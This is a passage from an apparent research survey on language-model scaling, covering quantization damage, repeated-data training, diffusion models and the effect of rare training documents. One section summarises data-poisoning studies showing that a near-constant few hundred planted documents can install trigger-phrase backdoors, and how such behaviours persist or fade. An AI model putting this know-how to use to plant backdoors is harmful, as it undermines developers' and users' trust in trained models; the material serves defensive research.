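Some growth with D remains. It appeared at both sizes under cosine schedules and at 70 million parameters under warmup–stable–decay, and the 160-million-parameter model showed a slight increase even during its constant stage. The difference between the two sizes may be an effect of the data ratio. When both train on the same text, the 70-million-parameter model sees more than twice as many tokens per parameter, so an effect that starts only at high ratios would appear in it first.

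The cooldown experiment stopped at 625 tokens per parameter, but the median for released models below a billion parameters is about 6,800. SmolLM3 passed 3,000 without much change, but its developers cooled it down only once, at the end. Cooling down a similar model from several points in its training run would directly test whether finished models become more fragile at the ratios developers use.

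*When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) disputes that learning-rate decay alone causes this loss of accuracy. It applies a simple 4-bit rounding method to all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia's 160-million-parameter model, which ended at about 1,900 tokens per parameter. The damage from rounding stayed limited through a plateau of roughly 70,000 steps, then grew from 11% to 517% while the model's perplexity before rounding barely changed. The growth began when perplexity before rounding stopped improving, not when the learning rate started to fall. According to the paper, the likely cause is that training kept changing the weights after the model had converged.

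The timing is weak evidence against the learning rate as the explanation, because a cosine schedule lowers the rate slowly at first. In a single run, the learning rate, the token count and the degree of convergence also change together. Roughly the last 45,000 of Pythia's 143,000 steps probably repeat earlier text, which is why Ouyang and colleagues left them out.

A more informative experiment in the same paper continued training from a checkpoint just before the growth began, using three learning rate schedules across nine runs. Periodically restarting the learning rate at a high value caused more damage than the ordinary cosine schedule in every comparison. A gentler schedule that alternated between higher rates and settled low-rate phases reduced the damage by 2.2 percentage points on average. So the schedule affects the damage, but raising the learning rate late in training can make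 it worse.

*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 76 quantized models from five families and finds that, at the same number of bits, accuracy loss varies widely with model size, rounding method and type of task. Released models of different sizes usually also differ in data ratio and training settings, so the comparison cannot show how much of the variation is due to parameter count.

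Developers can reduce the accuracy loss by rounding during training, so that the weights adapt to it. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained at lower precision degraded less when rounded further. The learning-rate schedule may also not need adjusting for each bit width when rounding is part of training. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) tested models below 100 million parameters at 16, 8 and 6 bits. The same schedule was best at all three precisions, with the learning rate decaying over the last third of the run. However, 6 bits is a fairly mild setting, and the studies of rounding after training found the worst damage at 4 bits and below.

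Another approach is to skip the learning-rate decay and average several recent checkpoints from the constant stage, which also smooths out noise in the weights. In Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' test on their 160-million-parameter model, the averaged model was worse than the models trained with decay before rounding, but better than all of them after 3-bit rounding.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, accept that decay can make a model more sensitive to rounding and work out what averaging does instead. If checkpoint d steps back in the series has weight $w_d$ in the average, then

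$$\text{lag} = \sum_d d\,w_d, \qquad \text{noise} = \sum_d w_d^2$$

Lag is the average age of the checkpoints, which measures how much recent progress the average misses. Noise is the share of the random variation between checkpoints that remains after averaging, assuming the variation is independent across checkpoints. An equal average of ten checkpoints has a lag of 4.5 and a noise of 0.10. Giving newer checkpoints linearly more weight cuts the lag to 3 but raises the noise to 0.13.

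Wang and colleagues show that coarser rounding makes noise more harmful relative to lag. On OPT-125M, the newer-weighted average did better at 4 bits, but the equally weighted average did better at 2. A developer who chooses an averaging method by testing at 4 bits can therefore choose the wrong one for a 2-bit model.

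## Rare documents: share of the data or number of exposures

Most text in a training set resembles a great deal of other text in it. Some documents do not, such as pages that an attacker has planted or questions copied from a benchmark. If n unusual documents of ℓ tokens each enter a run of D tokens, their share of the training data is

$$p = \frac{n\ell}{D}$$

An experiment with a single value of D cannot show whether the effect of these documents depends on the number of exposures n or the share p, because the two rise together. Increasing D while holding n fixed can distinguish the two. If the share matters, the added text dilutes the documents until they have no effect. If the number of exposures matters, the same few documents affect the model however much other text surrounds them.

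### What a fixed percentage implied

Data poisoning is the deliberate planting of training documents that give a model an unwanted behavior. Researchers have often measured the planted text as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for instance, altered 0.1% of the pretraining data and trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage, the number of documents required grows with the training set, and large models are harder to poison than small ones because developers train them on more text. Anthropic, the AI company, calls this way of measuring unrealistic because experiments on large models would include amounts of planted text that would probably never occur.

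Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters at about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. Each of these eight combinations of N and D received 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. They used three random seeds for each combination and document count, which made 72 models.

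The planted documents were meant to train a model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and to write normally otherwise. The team compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the phrase, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a clear effect. No model learned the behavior from 100 documents, but every model learned it from 250, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

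| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12B | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2B | 40B | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7B | 140B | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13B | 260B | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The rare documents' share of the data fell about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the effect stayed roughly the same. The models also learned the behavior at similar points in training, especially in the runs with 500 documents.

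The experiment shows only that the required number of documents lies between 100 and 250 at every model size. The number could therefore rise undetected by a factor of up to 2.5 from the smallest model to the largest, which is still far less than the 22-fold rise that a fixed percentage would require.

### Separating model size from the amount of text

The comparison across the four sizes cannot show that clean text has no effect, because N and D grew together. Larger models may learn more from each document, while additional clean text may weaken what they learn. If the two effects cancel at a constant data ratio, the required number of documents will look constant even though both N and D matter. Souly and colleagues note that if extra clean data dampens the documents' effect even slightly, greater model size must be making up for it.

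Some evidence suggests that size does increase susceptibility. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted text, and then gave them all the same clean post-training. In their most effective setup, the planted behavior appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. D, n and p were constant, so they can't explain the increase. But tokens per parameter fell from 167 to 25 as size increased, so the smallest model was also the most overtrained.

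Souly and colleagues' half-length and double-length runs are a better test of D, because D varies fourfold while N stays fixed. The effect was again similar. One pair of runs also nearly isolates N, since the 600-million-parameter model with double data was trained on 24 billion tokens and the 2-billion-parameter model with half data on 20 billion.

These runs cover only 10 to 40 tokens per parameter. Most developers no longer follow the Chinchilla ratio, and released dense models have medians from about 210 to 6,800 tokens per parameter, depending on their size. A dilution effect too weak to notice over a fourfold range could still be large over a fiftyfold one, so the experiment shows only that the required number is nearly constant near the Chinchilla ratio.

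### Gradient steps and clean training

To study the learning process more closely, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, this time with planted examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a phrase. When they varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%, the model's success rate still depended mainly on the number of planted examples it had seen.

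However, packing many planted examples into one batch made each of them less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of gradient steps on such examples. Ten examples contribute to ten updates if each is in a different batch, but to only one if they are all in the same batch. When a few hundred documents are scattered through a long pretraining run, nearly every one falls in a different batch, so the number of documents is almost the same as the number of updates they contribute to.

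If the effect of rare documents depends on the updates they produce, it should also depend on the size of those updates. In fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a sixteenfold cut in the learning rate raised the number of planted examples needed for an 80% success rate from 20 to 90. The amount of clean data mattered much less. A formula fitted to similar experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model implies that a hundredfold increase in the total number of examples raises the number of planted examples needed for a 50% success rate by only about a fifth. Souly and colleagues warn that the form of this formula is sensitive to their fitting choices.

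They also taught the behavior to Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 training steps. At the same learning rate, all three learned it within four batches made up entirely of planted examples, even though the last checkpoint had already seen about four times as much clean text as the first. This does not test whether later clean text dilutes the effect of planted examples, because all the clean text came before them.

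The behavior slowly faded when training continued on clean data. The rate depended on how the team had mixed the planted examples into the batches, but they tested only three mixtures and could not find a general rule. They followed the fading for at least 1,700 steps, which is only about half a token per parameter for a model of this size. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens over hundreds of tokens per parameter, which research on leaked benchmark questions has done more to answer.

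### How models forget benchmark questions

*Contamination* occurs when test questions end up in the training data, so a model can score well by remembering the answers. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, varied N and D separately to see when this inflates scores. They trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on web text and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, some 4 times and others up to 144 times. They compared accuracy on these questions with accuracy on 10,000 questions kept out of the data, after removing near-duplicates that might have leaked answers between the groups.

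At a constant 7 billion tokens, four copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in the 124-million-parameter model and by 20 in the 1.6-billion-parameter model. At a constant 124 million parameters, training on more text reduced the gain from copies. Twelve copies raised accuracy by 18 points when training lasted twice the Chinchilla amount, but had no detectable effect at 15 times that amount.

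Bordt and colleagues then increased N and D together at the Chinchilla ratio. The last three columns show the gain in accuracy over the held-out questions, in percentage points.

| Parameters | Held-out accuracy | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 42.2% | 5.9 | 14.7 | 54.2 |
| 350M | 44.7% | 11.0 | 25.2 | 50.8 |
| 774M | 49.2% | 15.6 | 32.1 | 46.9 |
| 1.6B | 52.1% | 15.6 | 30.3 | 43.3 |

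The decline in the last column is a ceiling effect, since every model answered about 95% of those questions correctly. In the 4-copy column, the gain nearly tripled even though each question's share of the training data fell about 13-fold. As in the poisoning experiments, a fixed number of exposures had no less effect when the model and its training set grew in proportion.

To see why longer training removed the effect, the team trained a 124-million-parameter model for 15 times the Chinchilla amount and inserted the questions only between one and two times that amount. The advantage on those questions peaked at the end of that window and shrank considerably over the next multiple. After five further multiples of clean text, it disappeared even for questions the model had seen 144 times. The new text mattered, because the advantage did not fall to zero when the model kept rereading the same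 100 million tokens.

Larger models also forget. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of several benchmarks into the training of OLMo-7B, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After another 25,000 steps, the model had lost 87% of that gain. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo model forgot in fewer tokens, but the two models' forgetting curves nearly matched when the team scaled the number of tokens by the ratio of the models' sizes. This suggests that the speed of forgetting depends on new tokens per parameter, though two models are weak evidence for a general rule. Measured this way, the curves cover about 12 tokens per parameter.

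Short training can therefore overstate how much contamination inflates the scores of released models. In a 774-million-parameter model trained at the Chinchilla ratio, four copies of a question add 16 points. A released model of that size has typically trained on hundreds of times as much text, most of it after any given copy, so four copies would probably add less. The effect may not shrink as much if the copies appear near the end of training, which leaves little time for forgetting, or if a larger web crawl contains more copies, so that their share of the data does not fall.

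### Weight decay as one cause of forgetting

Weight decay makes the direct contribution of an old update fade. After later steps with learning rates $\eta_i$ and weight decay λ, the fraction that remains is

$$w = \prod_i (1-\eta_i\lambda)$$

Bordt and colleagues continued training their contaminated 124-million-parameter model with four weight decay values. The model forgot faster at higher values, and in each case it forgot faster than past updates fade under the formula. If this also holds in larger runs, developers can estimate the minimum amount of forgetting from their training settings alone. By this estimate, OLMo-7B has forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%, assuming Llama's weight decay was 0.1. The estimate is rough because an early update also influences every update after it, and models forget to some extent even without weight decay.

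### Do the two results conflict?

Souly and colleagues report that the amount of clean data hardly matters, while Bordt and colleagues report that enough of it removes the effect. The results mostly agree where the experiments overlap, since neither team found much dilution near the Chinchilla ratio. Bordt and colleagues' 124-million-parameter model even gained slightly more from 12 copies at twice the Chinchilla amount of data (18 points) than at the Chinchilla amount (15 points), so a comparison over a narrow range would have missed that the effect disappears at higher ratios. The strong dilution appeared at ratios outside the range of the poisoning experiments.

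The spacing between exposures may explain both results. With 250 documents spread over 20 tokens per parameter, a model of any size sees one every 0.08 tokens per parameter, which leaves little time for forgetting. At the median data ratios of released models, the gap would be 0.8 tokens per parameter for models of 10 to 100 billion parameters, 4 for those of 1 to 10 billion and 27 for smaller ones. OLMo-7B lost most of its gain within about 12 tokens per parameter, so a small, heavily overtrained model might forget each document before seeing the next, while a larger one might not.

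That prediction assumes that models forget planted behaviors as quickly as they forget benchmark questions, which nobody has established. Bordt and colleagues warn that distinctive strings may behave differently. The learning tasks also differ, because all 250 planted documents teach the same rule, while each benchmark question needs its own answer.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on dilution in larger models. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens, and inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times. The 8-billion-parameter model memorized less on nearly every task when the same number of copies was spread through the larger corpus. It also memorized from fewer copies than the smaller model when both trained on the same corpus.

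Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. Their comparison shows that the share matters when the number of copies is fixed, but it leaves open whether the number of copies also matters for a given share. Their models could be used for a rough test of this, since 16 copies in 100 billion tokens and 64 copies in 500 billion are nearly the same share.

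Memorization also depended on when the inserted texts appeared in training. A 1-billion-parameter model that saw them only in the first quarter of training had not retained them by the end. One that saw them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model that saw them throughout.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) extended work on contamination to mathematics problems that require a written solution. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing up to 3,162 copies of a test set, at 1 to 16 times the Chinchilla ratio. Additional fresh text lowered the test set loss for models with little contamination but raised it for heavily contaminated ones, which were losing memorized solutions.

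Extra text switched from helping to hurting at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model, but at 1 copy for the 93-million-parameter model. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that larger models lose the benefit of contamination more readily. The evidence is weak because they trained only one model for each combination of size and number of copies. The copied texts were also far from rare, since 32 copies made up about 7% of the smallest model's data at the Chinchilla ratio.

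### When neither number is enough

Damage to general quality follows a different pattern from a behavior tied to one phrase. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

Bad text that competes with good text in all contexts should do more harm as its share of the training data grows. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger phrase for a planted behavior, so training on it does little to remove that behavior. But share alone did not determine the damage to general quality, because C and a changed during training and both increased with model size.

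Fine-tuning results are also mixed. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes one case in which 2,000 unusual examples out of 5,000 had as much effect as 4,000 out of 10,000, so the effect depended on their share of the data rather than their number.

Clean examples can even strengthen the effect of unusual ones, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples that linked a name in the prompt to answering in German. After they added 100,000 similar examples without the name or the link to German, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts containing the name. Training on the original 5,000 examples alone had no effect, even when it lasted equally long, so the number of steps doesn't explain the result.

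Neither the share rule nor the count rule holds here. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was zero when none or all of the examples were unusual, and it peaked at 59% when 30% were unusual. The effect still required a minimum number of unusual examples. In a related experiment on a smaller model, 600 unusual examples among many clean ones produced the trait in 77% of responses, but 100 produced it in only 8%.

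Clarke and colleagues propose that clean examples provide a contrast. If every example contains the name, training does not teach the model to connect the trait with the name specifically. Pretraining data contains many clean examples, which may be why a few hundred planted documents can teach a model such a specific response. If so, extra clean text would help a model learn when to show a behavior, until the gaps between exposures became long enough for the model to forget it.

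## Training on repeated data

Researchers with a small corpus often train on all of it many times, which raises the number of training tokens, D, but not the number of unique tokens, U. If a model with 100 million parameters is trained for 20 passes over 100 million tokens, it gets 20 training tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, but only one unique token per parameter.

Academic models are often trained on a limited supply of text. Some cover languages or subjects with little text available. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, note that filtering one large web collection leaves on the order of 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. Other researchers deliberately choose a small corpus to study a shortage of text with little compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates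 that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by only 3%.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. They kept the form of the Chinchilla law but replaced D with *effective data*, D′, the number of fresh tokens that would have been equally useful:

$$D' = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

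Here R is the number of epochs and R* is a fitted constant that sets how fast repeats lose their value. The formula assumes that in each pass the model learns a fixed fraction of what it has not yet learned from the text. Each repeat is then worth a constant fraction of the one before, and adding up the passes gives approximately the expression above.

Muennighoff and colleagues estimated R* at about 15.4. For 4 and 40 epochs that gives

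$$D'_{4} = U\left[1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-3/15.4}\right)\right] \approx 3.7\,U$$

$$D'_{40} = U\left[1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-39/15.4}\right)\right] \approx 15.2\,U$$

Training for four epochs is worth almost as much as training once on four times as much unique text, while forty epochs are worth about as much as fifteen times the text. The fortieth pass contributes 8% of what a pass over fresh text would, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times the unique text. With 100 million unique tokens, the fitted law predicts that repeating raises the loss by 0.03 nats after 4 epochs and 0.25 nats after 40, compared with training on the same amount of fresh text. A direct test at a much larger scale agrees with the four-epoch estimate. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass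 over 178 billion.

The formula allows the loss to flatten but never to rise. The loss did rise in some runs because the models *overfitted*, learning details of the training text that do not help on other text. Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out of the fit, since a developer can stop training earlier. They also suspected that poor settings caused the rise and that better *regularization* (any technique that discourages overfitting) would prevent it.

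"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" treats surplus parameters like repeated tokens. Parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the amount of unique text add less and less. The constant that sets how quickly their value decays is 5.3, compared with 15.4 for repeated tokens. Surplus parameters therefore lose their value sooner, so the paper's scaling law recommends spending extra compute mostly on more epochs. The paper tests this with two models trained with the same compute on 25 billion unique tokens. The model sized by the new law had 27% fewer parameters than the one sized by the Chinchilla law and reached a lower loss.

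### The cost of repeating depends on model size

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, modeled overfitting directly. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs and used it to predict the others as though every repeated token were fresh. The real losses were higher than predicted. The excess grew faster than the number of repeats, and it was worse for larger models and smaller corpora. Their simplest law adds one term for it:

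$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(UR)^{\beta}} + P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

Repeated tokens still reduce the data term, but each repeat also adds a penalty in proportion to the number of parameters per unique token. A more accurate version has four constants in the penalty:

$$P\,(R-1)^{\delta}\left(\frac{N}{U^{\gamma}}\right)^{\kappa}$$

At the usual weight decay of 0.1, δ is 1.68 and κ is 1.35, so doubling either the number of repeats or the number of parameters more than doubles the penalty. Lovelace and colleagues fitted a separate law for a weight decay of 1.0. For 200 million unique tokens, the two laws predict these losses in nats:

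| Epochs | 50M, decay 0.1 | 250M, decay 0.1 | 500M, decay 0.1 | 50M, decay 1.0 | 250M, decay 1.0 | 500M, decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.31 | 3.90 | 3.78 | 4.35 | 3.90 | 3.76 |
| 4 | 3.68 | 3.30 | 3.23 | 3.78 | 3.33 | 3.21 |
| 8 | 3.50 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.62 | 3.20 | 3.12 |
| 16 | 3.39 | 3.41 | 4.03 | 3.52 | 3.18 | 3.25 |

At the usual weight decay, the best model size depends on how long training runs. The 500-million-parameter model performs best after four epochs and the 250-million one after eight. After sixteen, the smallest model performs as well as the middle one and far better than the largest. Extra parameters would therefore seem to help on a small corpus if a researcher trained all three models for four epochs, but to hurt if the researcher trained them for sixteen.

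This law also calls for larger models trained for fewer epochs. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the best choice under the Chinchilla law, which counts repeated tokens as new ones, is 700 million parameters and 10 epochs. It is 950 million parameters and 7 epochs under Muennighoff and colleagues' law, and 2.2 billion and 3 under the new law. Lovelace and colleagues trained all three models and got perplexities of 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7, respectively. The largest model, which did best, is nearly twice the size of any used in the fit, so this is a fairly demanding test.

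Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement with the 2023 advice to the constants for size and data. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted these to data points from the Chinchilla study, and the resulting law explained only 71% of the variation in their own single-epoch runs. After Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to those runs, the law explained 99%, the discount for surplus parameters practically disappeared, and the 2023 law also favored larger models with fewer epochs. This convincingly explains the fitted law, but not why the smaller model performed better when Muennighoff and colleagues trained a pair on 25 billion tokens. The pair used about 300 times as much compute as the largest test in the 2026 paper, so the better allocation at that scale is still uncertain.

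### Size or weak regularization

The right half of the table suggests that much of the damage is not due to model size itself. At eight epochs, the 500-million-parameter model performs worse than the 250-million-parameter model when weight decay is 0.1, but better when it is 1.0.

Kim and colleagues tested this more thoroughly on 200 million tokens of web text. They started with a standard recipe, which kept weight decay at 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. With this recipe, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. They then tuned weight decay as well.

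| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best learning rate | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 300M | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 600M | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |
| 1.4B | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |

With these settings the loss fell at every step up in size, and it closely followed

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

with N in billions. The largest model had 140 times as many parameters per unique token as the Chinchilla ratio implies.

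In this table, the best weight decay rises with model size, to about 30 times the standard value, while the best learning rate falls. Their product, the fraction by which AdamW shrinks each weight at every step, is 0.24%, 0.48%, 0.32% and 0.32% for the four models, with no steady trend. With the standard weight decay and the same learning rates, it would be 0.01% to 0.03%. Much stronger shrinkage than the standard recipe provides worked best for all four models, but it is less clear that the larger ones needed more than the smaller ones.

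The earlier overfitting therefore came from large size combined with weak regularization. Larger models did worse when weight decay stayed at 0.1 but better when it was tuned. Even after tuning, the two larger models did best with half as many epochs, so size still had some effect. Lovelace and colleagues also found that a weight decay of 1.0 cut the penalty coefficient P by about 70% but did not eliminate it. They used the same weight decay and learning rate for every size, so some of the remaining penalty may be due to imperfect tuning.

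Strong weight decay raised the loss at every budget Lovelace and colleagues tested in single-epoch runs with the best division of compute between model size and data. With 250 million unique tokens, they estimated that it starts to help at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Below that budget, the usual setting should be better because training involves fewer repeats and smaller models. At three times that budget, strong weight decay lowered the perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3. Researchers who use a recipe tuned on fresh text can therefore underestimate how well large models perform on repeated text, while using a recipe tuned on repeated text wastes compute when text is plentiful.

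### Several small models in place of one large one

Kim and colleagues reduced the loss on the same 200 million tokens beyond what regularization had achieved by training *ensembles*, groups of models that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and averaging the members' predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a loss below 3.43 nats, the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

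| Approach, on 200M unique tokens | Estimated best loss |
|---|---|
| One model, weight decay 0.1 | 3.75 |
| One model of unlimited size, tuned weight decay | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300M models | 3.34 |
| The same, with members tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

The first figure comes from trained models. The others are limits of fitted curves, and the last relies on one set of curves extrapolated from another. Results from trained ensembles still support the ranking. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models they trained, and 2.09 times as much to match a single tuned model of that size.

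The best settings for an ensemble were different from those for a single model, so tuning a single model would not have found them. The ensemble did better when its members were trained for about twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, although each member then overfitted more than a model tuned for use alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that this leads each member to learn different features of the text.

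They also compressed an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models into a single model of that size. They had the ensemble generate new text, then trained a fresh model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained on the original text alone. Since a 300-million-parameter network can reach 3.36, the higher loss cannot have been due to a shortage of parameters. The curve of loss against size for models trained only on the original text therefore measured both how well the training method used scarce text and how much a network of each size can represent.

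These experiments used extremely little unique data relative to model size. Kim and colleagues trained their main models on between 0.14 and 1.3 unique tokens per parameter, whereas released models typically train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter. The pattern held when they raised the corpus to 1.6 billion tokens, but their largest model still had only about one unique token per parameter.

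### Latent feedback or more epochs

Repeating data does less harm when there is more unique text per parameter. Huang and colleagues trained on at least 12.5 unique tokens per non-embedding parameter for up to four epochs, tuned the learning rate and weight decay, and saw no overfitting at any size. They also let R* vary with the number of unique tokens per parameter. In their fit, R* is about 6 at 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, 15 at 100 and 27 at 400, which makes four epochs equivalent to 3.3, 3.7 and 3.8 epochs of fresh data, respectively. The 2023 value of 15.4 is best read as an average over one collection of runs.

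Their main comparison was between latent feedback and extra epochs at equal compute. Latent feedback usually needs a second pass through the network in training, which makes each token about 20 to 27% more expensive. The winner depends on the amount of unique text per parameter:

| Compute budget, in epochs of a plain transformer | Latent feedback wins above this many unique tokens per parameter |
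|---|---|
| 1 | about 75 |
| 2 | 33 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 12 |

With a budget of one epoch, a model with latent feedback misses text that the plain transformer would see for the first time, which is a large loss when text is scarce. With a budget of four epochs, it misses only repeats, which are less useful. Latent feedback makes the model behave as though it had 10 to 19% more parameters, which helps most when the model has plenty of text and its size limits its performance.

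Model size again mattered far less than the amount of unique text per parameter. With 100 unique tokens per parameter and a budget of two epochs, latent feedback saved 15% to 18% of the compute at all three sizes tested, from 60 to 271 million parameters. The fitted law also predicted the difference between the two methods at 778 million parameters, a size left out of the fit, to within 0.05% of the loss.

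All these savings assume that the model's size is already fixed. Huang and colleagues point out that if the developer can choose the size, a plain transformer with 20 to 27% more parameters takes the same compute to train and does slightly better than a smaller one with latent feedback. According to their law, its loss would be 0.006 to 0.012 nats lower in every combination they fitted. The larger transformer costs more to run and needs more memory, so latent feedback still makes sense for a developer with a limit on running costs.

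### Diffusion or left-to-right prediction

An *autoregressive* language model, the usual kind, predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked *diffusion* language model is trained with a random share of the tokens hidden, from almost none to nearly all, and predicts them from the remaining text on both sides. Earlier comparisons in which each model saw its text once found that diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. Because those studies increased fresh text together with compute, it was unclear whether diffusion models needed more text or only more training.

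Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, separated the two by fixing U at 25, 50 or 100 million tokens. They trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, for up to 800 epochs. On 100 million tokens, with the compute-optimal setup for a single epoch, the autoregressive model had a loss of 7.07 and the diffusion model 10.65. The best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50 epochs, and longer training made the loss worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs, near the end of the range tested, and showed no overfitting. The fitted R* was 31 for autoregressive models and 494 for diffusion models.

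The compute at which diffusion catches up grows as U to the power of 2.17, where U is the number of unique tokens, so a corpus with ten times as many unique tokens needs about 150 times the compute. The fitted formula puts the crossover at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for 100 million unique tokens and 3 × 10³⁰ for 10 trillion, which is several million times the compute used to train Gopher. The second figure is a huge extrapolation, but it suggests that diffusion's advantage is confined to small corpora.

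Diffusion's lead over autoregressive models may partly reflect tuning. Prabhudesai and colleagues took their settings from Muennighoff and colleagues, including a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. They argue that this slightly favored the autoregressive models, because the recipe came from work on such models. But the recipe was not designed to prevent overfitting over dozens of epochs. On a corpus twice the size, Kim and colleagues estimate that stronger regularization lowers the best loss of autoregressive models by 0.32 nats, double diffusion's lead of 0.16. The two studies used different text, so this comparison is only rough.

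In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested the objection by training 600-million-parameter models for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens.

| Training method | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.1 | 46.8% |
| Autoregressive, with random input tokens hidden | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.5 | 50.0% |
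| Autoregressive, 10% dropout in the feed-forward blocks | 51.3% |

With either form of stronger regularization, the autoregressive model outperformed diffusion. Hiding input tokens while keeping the ordinary left-to-right task gave almost the same result as diffusion, so Gao and colleagues attribute diffusion's data efficiency to the random hiding of tokens.

Prabhudesai and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar experiment. Hiding input tokens or applying dropout to attention did not lower the validation loss of a 140-million-parameter autoregressive model over 50 epochs. Training on the same text in several different orders did help, and with 16 orders the loss came close to that of diffusion. The mechanism is unsettled because the experiments differ in how they hid the tokens, how they measured success and how much unique text they used per parameter (about 0.7 tokens in one and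 5 in the other). Gao and colleagues also gave the extra regularization only to the autoregressive models. A fair comparison would tune it for both kinds of model, which neither paper does. For now, the evidence supports the narrower claim that diffusion beats autoregressive training with standard settings when text is scarce and compute is plentiful.

### Which data filter is best

Developers usually filter web text before training. A strict filter raises the average quality but leaves fewer unique tokens, so the value of repeated tokens affects which filter they should choose. Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens and a strict filter that keeps a tenth of them. A run of 400 billion tokens takes four passes over the filtered text, which loses little compared with training on fresh tokens. A run of 4 trillion takes forty passes. By the 2023 formula, those forty passes are worth 1.5 trillion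 fresh tokens, while four passes over the unfiltered text are worth 3.7 trillion. The filtered tokens would have to be about two and a half times as useful to compensate. The best filter can therefore depend on the length of the run, even if the model stays the same size.

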